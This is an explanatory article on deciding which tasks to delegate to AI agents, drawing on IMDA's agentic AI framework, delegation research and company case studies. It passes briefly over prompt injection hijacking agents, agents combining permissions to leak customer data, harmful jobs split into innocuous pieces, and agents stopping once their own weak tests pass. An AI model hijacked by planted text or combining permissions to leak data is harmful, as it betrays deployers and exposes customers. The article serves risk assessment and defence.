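# Deciding which tasks are safe to delegate to AI systems, and setting common standards across countries

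## What it means to delegate a task to an AI system

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it the task and some authority to decide how to do it. Companies, public bodies and regulators have to decide which tasks a system may do alone, which it may do only under a person's supervision, and which should stay with people. They often reach different decisions about the same task. Refunding a customer is a simple example that involves most of the difficulties.

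Suppose a customer writes to a software company to cancel a subscription and get the last payment back. The company gives the request to an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent, describes how its product does this job. The agent extracts the key details from the customer's message, logs in to the account system through a browser, as an employee would, and finds the subscription. It collects the dates and the plan from the billing system, checks them against the company's refund policy, and returns to the billing system to start the cancellation and calculate the refund. The company can configure the agent to stop before this last step and show a summary to a person for approval.

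An AI agent handling refund requests has to work out what the customer wants and whether the policy covers it. A fixed program that refunds every cancellation that arrives within 14 days has nothing to decide, so using it isn't delegation in any interesting sense. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from splitting a job into parts. Whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

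How much the company has handed over depends on the agent's action-space and its autonomy, which the company can adjust separately. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take with the tools and permissions it has. Autonomy is how far it may decide its own steps without human approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes this distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent that can read billing records but not change them has a small action-space, even if it is free to choose what to look up and in what order. An agent that can pay out any sum, but must follow a set procedure and get human approval before each payment, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

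The developer builds the AI model or system (the EU legal term is "provider", meaning whoever places a system on the market). The deployer, here the software company, uses the system in its own work. The users are the people who deal with the agent directly, either as employees who approve its refunds or as customers who write to it. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that builds its own refund agent is both developer and deployer.

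### Can it, may it, and who answers for it

Delegating a refund to an AI agent raises three separate questions: whether the agent can do it, whether it is safe to let it, and who is responsible for the result. People tend to treat a good answer to the first as an answer to all three.

The company can test the agent's capability, for example by running it on 1,000 old refund requests and comparing its decisions with those of trained staff. If 990 match, the agent is good at refunds, but the score doesn't show how much harm the other ten decisions would have caused. The agent might have overpaid ten customers by a few dollars, or sent one customer's bank details to another.

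Safety depends on what happens in those ten cases, and on what the agent can access when something goes wrong. IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome, all of which can occur in a refund. The agent can pay the wrong amount, exceed its authority by skipping a required approval, treat some groups of customers more generously than others, leak personal data, or overload the billing system with requests. Some of these failures can occur even when the agents are capable. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Both follow their instructions, but the customer is promised a refund that the company doesn't pay.

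Tomašev and colleagues describe a related weakness using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone covers any request that does not trigger a hard prohibition. For example, an agent whose rules do not mention repeated requests may grant a tenth refund request from the same address in a week, whereas a clerk would probably ask a colleague about it.

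The sources disagree about whether delegating a task also transfers accountability for it. Tomašev and colleagues include that transfer in delegation, since they are designing for long chains in which agents and people pass work to one another. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. For companies dealing with the public, IMDA's position is closer to what happens in practice. Courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy, according to *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article from the payments industry news site PYMNTS. So a company that lets an agent grant refunds remains liable for a bad one. The law is less clear when customers delegate. If a person's own shopping agent makes a costly mistake, the legal protections are "murky",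 as Bramwell reports in *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026).

### Risk and residual risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, which IMDA calls "impact". The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the refund agent overpays one customer in 100 by $40. The expected loss is 40 cents per request. Suppose it also exposes a customer's records once in 100,000 requests, and each exposure causes $40,000 in damage. The expected loss from these exposures is also 40 cents per request.

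The company would be unwise to treat these two risks as equal. It can book the overpayments as a running cost, but the exposure may lead a regulator to get involved, and much of the damage falls on a customer who never agreed to the risk. Anyone assessing a task therefore needs to consider likelihood and severity separately, as well as their product. Both depend on properties of the task, such as how easily the company can reverse a payment or check that it was right.

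Safeguards reduce either the severity of a mistake or its likelihood. A cap of 100 dollars per refund limits severity, and requiring a person to approve anything larger makes a big mistake less likely. IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that the agent cannot get around. A cap built into the payment system applies whatever the agent does, unlike one written in its instructions, which it might not follow.

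Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. With the cap in place, the agent can still quickly make thousands of small wrong payments. The approver can also approve large wrong payments because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. IMDA states that some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable. Two companies with the same agent and the same error rate can therefore reach opposite decisions about refunds without either making a factual mistake.

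### Laws, standards, guidance and company rules

Some rules about delegation are binding, so the company does not make every choice itself. Others are advice, and people who discuss "AI rules" often confuse the two.

A law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator with power to make rules, and breaking it can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. One example from California is relevant to the refund case. From January 1, 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Businesses will still need staff who can take those calls, even if they use a more accurate agent.

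A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to design, test or manage something. It usually binds an organisation only when a law, a contract or a buyer requires compliance. Standards writers use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's Human Factors Design Standard, requires designers to make automation failures unambiguously obvious to the user, but only recommends that nobody spend more than 20 minutes at a time on pure monitoring.

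There is no penalty for not following voluntary guidance. IMDA's framework is voluntary, and combines practices the agency recommends with case studies from companies. One advantage of guidance is that it can be revised quickly. IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and describes it as a living document.

A company rule, such as the 100-dollar cap, binds the people who work for the company, and the company can often build it into its software. The rule can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. IMDA reports that the Singapore branch of PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and that its internal guidance requires a person to review and approve every draft before anyone relies on it.

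One of these kinds of rule can also become another. A legislature can refer to a standard in a law, and a customer can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

### How the question changed between 1951 and 2026

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included 11 short statements comparing the abilities of people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the full list. People appeared to be better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines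 were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better.

Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would later build. Critics have since raised a more basic objection: automating a function changes the job left for the person, often in unplanned ways, so a designer cannot simply substitute a machine for a person. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good explanation of why people automate things, not as a manual for designers. Either way, Fitts's contribution was to make the division of work between people and machines a matter of comparing their capabilities.

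Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, described automation as a scale rather than a choice between person and machine. They drew on ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank had set out in 1978. At the first level the person does everything. At the fifth the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at the sixth the person has a limited time to veto it, and at the tenth the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The paper also divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), and a designer can choose a different level for each. The refund agent might gather the account data without supervision but still need approval to pay.

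Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale presents every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He argues that automation and control can increase together, and cites surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. His objection also holds for the refund case. A company could let the agent do all the work and still give a supervisor a clear log and a button that holds any payment for a day, an arrangement that a single scale cannot represent.

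Both of these approaches start from performance, whereas Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked what people want. They assembled 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story, and collected 1,000 responses from US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant rated one task on its difulty, its risk and their trust in the AI (half also rated their own motivation to do it), then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, or full automation. The most common choice was a person leading with AI help, and no task had an average preference for full automation.

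Trust was the best predictor of these preferences. The correlation between belief in the machine's ability and willingness to delegate was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Ratings of risk showed no statistically significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. This suggests that people's willingness to delegate may not vary with the stakes, which would make public opinion an unreliable guide to which tasks are safe to delegate. The evidence is thin, though, because each task had about five responses in each version of the survey, participants often disagreed, and they were judging AI as they imagined it in 2019. The paper's distinction between what AI can do and what it should do has lasted.

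By late 2026 that distinction has come to matter in practice, because agents now do much of what Fitts assigned to humans. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, advertises agents that process refunds, reset passwords and update shipping details without human intervention, where the deployer's permissions allow it. The company's description gives no error rate, but IMDA documents an agent doing comparable work at Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore. Dayos replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. About 60 per cent of requests now need no engineer. Other agents write code, test it and put it into service. A computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser.

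The deployer of such an agent can no longer rely on the tool's limits to keep it away from the wrong system, and has to decide what to forbid. Dayos does not let its agent make security changes or release software to live systems, because errors there would be severe and hard to undo. It plans to reconsider some of those tasks as safeguards improve.

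## Properties that make a task more or less safe to delegate

Eight properties affect whether a task is safe to delegate: severity, reversibility, verifiability, subjectivity, complexity, ambiguity, access to sensitive data and exposure to outside systems. The first two are Dayos's reasons for withholding security changes from its agent. Some properties affect how often an agent makes mistakes, some how much harm a mistake does, and some whether anyone notices it in time.

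### Severity and reversibility

Severity is the amount of harm a failure would cause. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. The two might make mistakes equally often, but a bad summary usually confuses a colleague, while a bad transaction loses money. Severity also depends on what relies on the result, so an error in a minor task like counting stock can do more harm when other systems place orders based on the count. In another of IMDA's examples, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to over- or under-ordering later in the supply chain.

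Reversibility is how easily and fully the effects of a task can be undone. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can rebook it, but one that sends the wrong email to a client can't take it back. IMDA adds that correcting a database entry may not be enough if the entry has already led to a contract or a sale. Tomašev and colleagues use reversibility to decide how a system should respond to a failure. If the effects are reversible, the system can automatically give the task to another agent. If they are irreversible and the task is critical, the system should stop or call a person. A deployer can often make a task more reversible by ending it one step earlier, for example by having the agent draft the email and a person send it.

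Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions that an agent takes with a tool) by customers' agents running on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 per cent of these actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Claude also classified the actions one at a time, so the figure would miss a series of reversible steps with an irreversible result.

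### Verifiability and subjectivity

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check whether a task was done correctly. A computer can check in milliseconds whether a program has sorted a list, but someone checking a report on whether a market will grow has to redo much of the research.

How easy code is to verify depends on who writes the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the specifications of 165 applications, asked them to write tests, and ran the tests on versions of each application with one planted fault. The agents' tests caught fewer than 60 per cent of the faults, although programs that agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82 per cent of the reference tests. In the *FeatureArc* benchmark (2026), agents extended a program in stages and usually stopped once their own tests passed. Only 52.7 per cent of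 those stages also passed tests the agents had not seen. The figure was 24.5 per cent for stages that followed a failed one.

A company that relies on an agent's own tests may have a much weaker check than it thinks. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, recommends testing an agent's code against something the agent did not write, such as the Linux kernel. If a test only uses the agent's code to write data and read it back, it can pass even when the code is wrong.

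Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo. A client can judge a logo in seconds, but nobody else can do it for them. By contrast, the correctness of a long mathematical proof is a matter of fact, though checking it by hand may take weeks.

Many tasks have an objective part and a subjective one. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes, nearly all of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, some because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others only because they were badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The maintainers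 also accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, which limits how precisely anyone can state an error rate for this kind of work.

### Complexity and ambiguity

A task is complex if it takes many steps or demands a lot of reasoning at each one. IMDA contrasts extracting action points from a meeting transcript with applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent with an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time. Real agents may do worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, attributes this to their limited ability to notice an early error and go back.

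People also supervise complex work less closely. In Anthropic's sample, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

An instruction or situation is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Refund my last order" is ambiguous if the customer placed two orders that day. Ambiguity is particularly troublesome because different agents can make the same mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on human programmers, asking AI agents to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 programs that passed 200 tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115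 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A company that asks a second agent to check the first one's reading of an unclear instruction may therefore get agreement on the wrong answer.

An agent can also stop to ask the user questions. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped on its own, 13 per cent of those stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

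### Sensitive data and outside systems

A task that uses sensitive data, such as retrieving patients' medical records, can cause harm even if the agent does it correctly. In Anthropic's study, where Claude rated the risk of actions from 1 to 10, retrieving medical records averaged 4.4, against 3.6 for releasing bug fixes to live websites. Once the wrong person has read a record, the disclosure can't be undone, even though looking up the record changes nothing in the database. IMDA considers the risk greater if the agent has a lasting memory, since it may carry one person's data into another session.

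Exposure to outside systems is the only factor that IMDA lists under both impact and likelihood. It raises the impact because an agent that sends data to other companies' systems can leak the data or overload those systems with requests. It raises the likelihood because text from outside may contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack the agent. This is more likely when an agent searches the web, where anyone can publish text, than when it searches an internal knowledge base written by trusted colleagues.

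These two properties are more dangerous together, because a hijacked agent can reveal only the data it can reach. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to answer questions from the public. It gave the agent a separate, curated dataset, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. The company expects to drop the vetting as the agent improves.

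### Three lists compared

Three recent lists cover these properties, each for a different purpose. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics for matching tasks with suitable agents or people: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background information the task needs, and how sensitive it is) and subjectivity. IMDA gives organisations ten factors for judging the risk of using an agent before they deploy it, five that affect impact and five that affect likelihood.

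Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start with an earlier question, which is whether the job calls for an agent at all. A task is a strong candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

1. Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
2. Success depends on interpreting unstructured or ambiguous information.
3. The task requires action across several systems.
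4. Someone can check progress against explicit criteria before harm occurs.
5. The team can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions.
6. The team states in advance how much better than a simpler method the agent must be, and how it will measure this.

Any one of four findings rules out using an agent, regardless of the other answers: a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, nobody can verify the outcome, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the designers want several agents only because the design looks neat.

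| Property | Tomašev and colleagues | IMDA | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Criticality | Tolerance of error; importance of the processes supported | Limited harm required; high stakes disqualify |
| Reversibility | Listed | Listed under impact | Irreversible actions disqualify |
| Verifiability | Listed | Absent | Checkable progress required; unverifiable outcomes disqualify |
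| Complexity | Complexity, duration | Task complexity, system complexity | Open-ended steps favour an agent |
| Ambiguity | Uncertainty | No separate factor | Ambiguous information favours an agent |
| Sensitive data | Contextuality | Listed under impact | No criterion |
| Outside systems | No separate entry | Listed under impact and likelihood | Action across systems favours an agent |
| Subjectivity | Listed | Absent | No criterion |

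All three lists include severity, reversibility and complexity. IMDA says complexity makes errors more likely, while Arora and colleagues treat it as a reason to use an agent. Both are right, because short, predictable tasks rarely need an agent, and agents are most likely to go wrong on the open-ended tasks that do.

Arora and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases. A hospital considers using agents to coordinate discharges, which involves comparing medication lists, dealing with insurers and drafting instructions. A software team considers using an agent to comment on code changes. The code reviewer is safer, since a developer sees each comment before it appears and can discard it. Yet it fails the test because the steps are predictable and the expected gain is small. A single call to a language model would be enough. The hospital system passes, provided that it reduces discharge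 delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patients. It avoids the ban on high-stakes actions only because clinicians, not the agents, sign discharge orders and send instructions to patients.

The most important property IMDA omits is verifiability. Consider an agent that reads public sources and advises a board on which company to buy. It has no sensitive data and cannot change anything, so it does well on several of IMDA's factors, but the board has no easy way to find out if the advice is wrong. Dayos filled part of this gap by asking whether a person could realistically review each kind of task.

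Tomašev and colleagues treat exposure to outside systems as a security problem rather than a property of the task. Arora and colleagues consider data only after the team has chosen an agent, when the team specifies what the agent may remember. They developed their criteria with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems. None of the three lists includes weights for trading one property against another or an entry for who bears the loss.

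### Contract-first decomposition

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, a way to delegate a task that nobody can check as a whole. The delegator decides how to check the result before assigning the work, and assigns only work that can be checked precisely. If an output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Some parts go to people, because they need human judgment or because no agent is reliable enough. *DelegateEval* (2026), which evaluates platforms for personal agents that deal with outside services, extends the idea from single tasks to whole platforms.

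Bank of Singapore, a private bank in IMDA's case studies, divides up one such task, though IMDA does not use the term. Its staff write memos on where a client's wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. The bank's AI agents do the narrow jobs of extracting figures, drafting and checking. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and again before approving the memo.

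Splitting a task among agents has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable, unimportant tasks, arranging and checking the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that when agents pass work up through layers of other agents, each summarising what it receives, a two-layer system delivers about 54 per cent of the findings that a single agent would, and a three-layer system about 29 per cent. The paper treats the loss per layer as an upper bound. About one in 16 instructions between agents goes off target. The paper also finds a benefit, because an error in a temporary agent's working memory disappears with that agent unless it gets into the summary.

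### When every part passes and the whole fails

One objection to contract-first decomposition is that parts can each pass their checks and still add up to a wrong or harmful whole. Suppose a client's dividend appears in both a tax filing and a dividend statement. An agent extracts both figures correctly and each passes its check, but the memo's total includes the dividend twice.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measured a similar failure in systems whose components each estimate the probability of part of a larger question. Each component's estimates can be consistent while the combined set breaks the rules of probability. For example, one component may give an event a 60 per cent chance of happening while another gives it a 50 per cent chance of not happening. Kotawala found inconsistencies in 33 to 94 per cent of the groups tested. A mathematical correction repaired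 these inconsistencies, but asking another language model to combine the estimates did not.

A system can also cause harm when each of its parts works correctly. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only two capabilities and an outcome that requires both. For example, suppose one agent can read customers' bank details but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but cannot read customer records. Each looks safe when inspected alone, but if the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the details. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contained a step that depended on a combination of capabilities in this way. Most such steps need not be dangerous (one example is issuing an itinerary once the flight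 and hotel are booked), but the figure shows that the conditions for the problem are common.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also deliberately break an illegal job into pieces that each look harmless, and that the harmful intent often becomes clear only when the results are combined. Contract-first decomposition doesn't prevent this, since every piece might pass its check.

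Testers can check the whole system as well as its parts. *TinyMonOS* reports that end-to-end tests are excellent at finding failures, because tests of single components cover only what the agent thought of. IMDA likewise advises companies to test agents individually and together. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that connections between agents form while the system runs, so testers cannot list them all beforehand.

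Testing a whole piece of work may show that it is wrong without showing which part is at fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an extreme case from the theory of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer. One system can split its argument into parts so that both systems know one part is wrong, but neither can find it in a feasible amount of computing time.

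For combinations of permissions, Spera offers a fast way to calculate everything a given set of capabilities can reach. The method requires a list of which capabilities enable which others, and deriving that list from records of agents' behaviour remains an open problem.

When a task is split among AI agents, the assembled result can be unsafe even if every part passes its check. The deployer therefore also has to check the assembled result against the original goal, and check what the agents' permissions allow in combination. Splitting a task does not make it verifiable if nobody can check the assembled result.

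### A decision rule, as an illustration

A simple calculation can show how the properties interact. The rule below is an illustration, not an established standard. Delegate a task if

B > V + p(1 − d)L + pdR

B is the benefit of delegating one case, compared with the best alternative. V is the cost of checking it. The agent makes an error at rate p, and the check catches a share d of those errors. An uncaught error costs L, and repairing a caught one costs R.

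AI systems are more likely to make errors on complex or ambiguous tasks. How verifiable a task is determines how much effort it takes to check the work and how likely a check is to catch an error. Errors do more harm when a task's possible consequences are severe or irreversible, and irreversible consequences also make recovery harder. Sensitive data increases the potential harm, and exposure to outside systems can increase both the harm and the chance of error. For subjective tasks, the chances of making and catching an error are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as one.

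Suppose an agent processes supplier invoices, saving $30 of staff time on each, and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Checking an invoice costs $5 and catches 90 per cent of errors. Repairing a caught error costs $50. The table shows the cost per invoice for two sizes of loss from an uncaught error.

| | L = $5,000 | L = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, V | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Uncaught errors, p(1 − d)L | $10.00 | $1,000.00 |
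| Caught errors, pdR | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Total cost | $15.90 | $1,005.90 |
| Benefit, B | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Decision | Delegate | Do not delegate |

The agent is equally accurate in both columns. In the first, delegation is worthwhile only because of the $5 check, without which the expected loss would be $100 per invoice. Even with the check, delegation is no longer worthwhile once an uncaught error costs more than about $12,000. If an uncaught error cost $500,000, the company would have to catch about 99.8 per cent of errors, or reduce the error rate to about one in 2,000, to justify delegation.

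### Where the rule fails

The calculation treats p and d as known, but the company has to estimate them from tests, and different plausible estimates can give different answers. If the check catches 60 per cent of errors instead of 90, the cost in the first column rises to $45.60 and the company should not delegate. The agents studied by Egashira and colleagues caught less than 60 per cent of the faults in their benchmark. The cost of rare errors is even harder to estimate. A test of 1,000 invoices with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. At a loss of $500,000, that rate would cost about $155 per invoice, five times the benefit.

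The rule does not account for many errors happening at once. It gives the same average cost whether the agent gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong every day or every invoice wrong on one day in 50. At 1,000 invoices a day, the bad day would produce 100 uncaught errors and a loss of $500,000, which a small company might not survive.

A second AI system used as a check may also share the first one's weaknesses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Redundancy still helps, but less than it would if failures were independent. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131,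 whereas with independent failures the number would have fallen almost to zero.

An error rate p measured on ordinary invoices does not hold under attack, because an attacker looks for an invoice that fools the agent and then sends many more like it. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that checks on single agents can miss failures that arise between them. For requests that an attacker can shape, a cautious company might set p to 1, which raises the cost in the first column to $550 per invoice. IMDA recommends threat modelling (working out the specific routes an attacker could take) and tracing where untrusted data can travel within the system.

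Finally, some harms can't be measured in money. IMDA warns of agents that treat groups unfairly when hiring staff or distributing grants. If a company's agent wrongly rejects job applicants from one ethnic group, the company could enter its expected legal costs as L, but these leave out the wrong done to the applicants, who receive none of the benefit B. The rule would permit any amount of discrimination if B were large enough.

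Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", mandatory checks that nobody may skip to save time or money, for some classes of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. A company should treat people's rights the same way, first ruling out any arrangement that would violate them and only then comparing the costs and benefits of the rest.

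## Sorting tasks into risk tiers and setting the AI's autonomy

A company with hundreds of kinds of task can't estimate error rates and losses for each one before delegating it. Organisations therefore group tasks with similar risks into risk tiers and apply the same limits and safeguards to every task in a tier. The tier determines how much autonomy the AI system has. The procedure has six steps: list the tasks, score each one, assign it a tier, attach limits to the tier, record the decision, and review it. Dayos, the Singapore-based company that replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent, completed most of these steps before the agent went live.

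### The procedure, with Dayos as the example

The list should contain kinds of task, not whole jobs. "IT support" is too broad to score, because it covers both resetting a password and changing the company's security settings. Dayos scored each type of IT ticket separately. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, would have teams classify every item of their planned work, even where AI only assists. Otherwise staff start giving AI tasks that nobody has decided to delegate.

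For each type of ticket, Dayos then asked how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. These questions correspond to severity, reversibility and a practical version of verifiability.

The company also needs a rule for combining several scores into one tier. IMDA, which published the case, gives neither Dayos's scale nor its rule, but the choice of rule can change a task's tier. Suppose a company scores tasks from 1 (safe) to 3 (dangerous), and deleting old user accounts gets 1 for severity, 3 for reversibility and 1 for oversight. The average is 1.7, which suggests light supervision. If the company uses the worst score instead, deletion goes into the strictest tier. Using the worst score leaves more work for people, but it prevents two good scores from offsetting a bad one. Dayos's most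 permissive tier requires both low severity and full reversibility, so its rule seems closer to using the worst score than the average.

| Dayos's tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied | A reviewer audits a selection of tickets biweekly |
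| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer approves the fix before anything runs |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work |

The limits in the fourth column give a tier its effect, but they work only as well as the tasks are sorted. At Dayos, the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so the company has delegated part of the sorting too. An agent that mistakes a change of permissions for a routine access request would treat it as Tier 1. A company can guard against this by withholding the system rights that Tier 3 work needs, so that the agent can't make the change even if it misreads the ticket.

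Bara suggests keeping a delegation registry, a table with five columns: task type, current tier, owner, evidence, and date of last review. The owner is a named person who is accountable for the output, even if they don't read all of it. Bara argues that when responsibility rests with a process instead, nobody has enough reason to keep checking carefully.

Reviews are necessary because scores go out of date when the model, its tools or its use changes. Bara makes it slower to increase an AI system's autonomy than to reduce it. This is meant to counter delivery pressure, which tends to increase delegation. A task needs at least three work cycles in Tier 1 before it can move to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4, with errors below a set threshold and no critical errors. For a team that works in two-week cycles, moving a task from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks.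 Any team member can move a task down immediately, without approval.

Dayos is reporting on its own agent, and it sells the platform the agent runs on. The only outcomes it reports are that it retired the old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs. Neither figure measures whether the agent handles tickets correctly, and IMDA's account contains no error rate or audit results. The 60 per cent is the share of tickets that Dayos chose to automate, not a success rate.

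Tier 1 errors may also do lasting damage, although Dayos claims they don't because every action in the tier is reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have read the files. The confirmation step doesn't help, since neither an employee who receives too much access nor an impostor who obtains a password reset has any reason to object.

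### Three other ways to draw tiers

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is more ambiguous when the data determine the answer less clearly. Risk here means the consequences of a wrong decision, including how hard they are to reverse, but not likelihood. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in operation in early 2026.

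| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns. Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: let AI act within set limits, with people monitoring and handling exceptions. Example: upgrading a customer's plan |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people and AI experiment. Example: drafting campaign ideas | Strategic: people decide, using AI's analysis. Example: managing the network's power use |

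One NZ's leaders set one absolute limit, never to get a customer's price wrong, and used it to decide which customer interactions to automate. Its marketing work shows how a task can move between cells of the matrix. Teams first had agents draft content, and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns and adapt them to customers' behaviour, which Sebastian and colleagues count as a move from exploratory to strategic. A company that classified "marketing" once and never reviewed it would miss this change. The matrix draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, so it reflects how managers think about delegation. No comparison shows that companies that use it have fewer failures.

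Bara scores tasks on structuredness, verifiability, the consequence of an error, and demonstrated capability, which is how well the AI has done this type of task for this team. A new system starts as "unproven" however well it has performed elsewhere. In Tier 1 the AI only assists. In Tier 2 it produces work that a person reviews in full before delivery. In Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20 per cent. In Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. A separate label, "AI-restricted", keeps a task with people because the stakes are high or staff need the practice.

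Demonstrated capability is a useful addition because it ties autonomy to a track record. But Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates. The matrix also omits some cases, such as well-structured, easily checked tasks at which the AI's record is only "emerging". In the paper's invented example, a software team puts an update to its user documentation in Tier 2, although the closest row of the matrix gives Tier 1, and the resulting update needs significant revision.

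Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify the user's role instead of the task. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, helping someone research the economic impact of generative AI:

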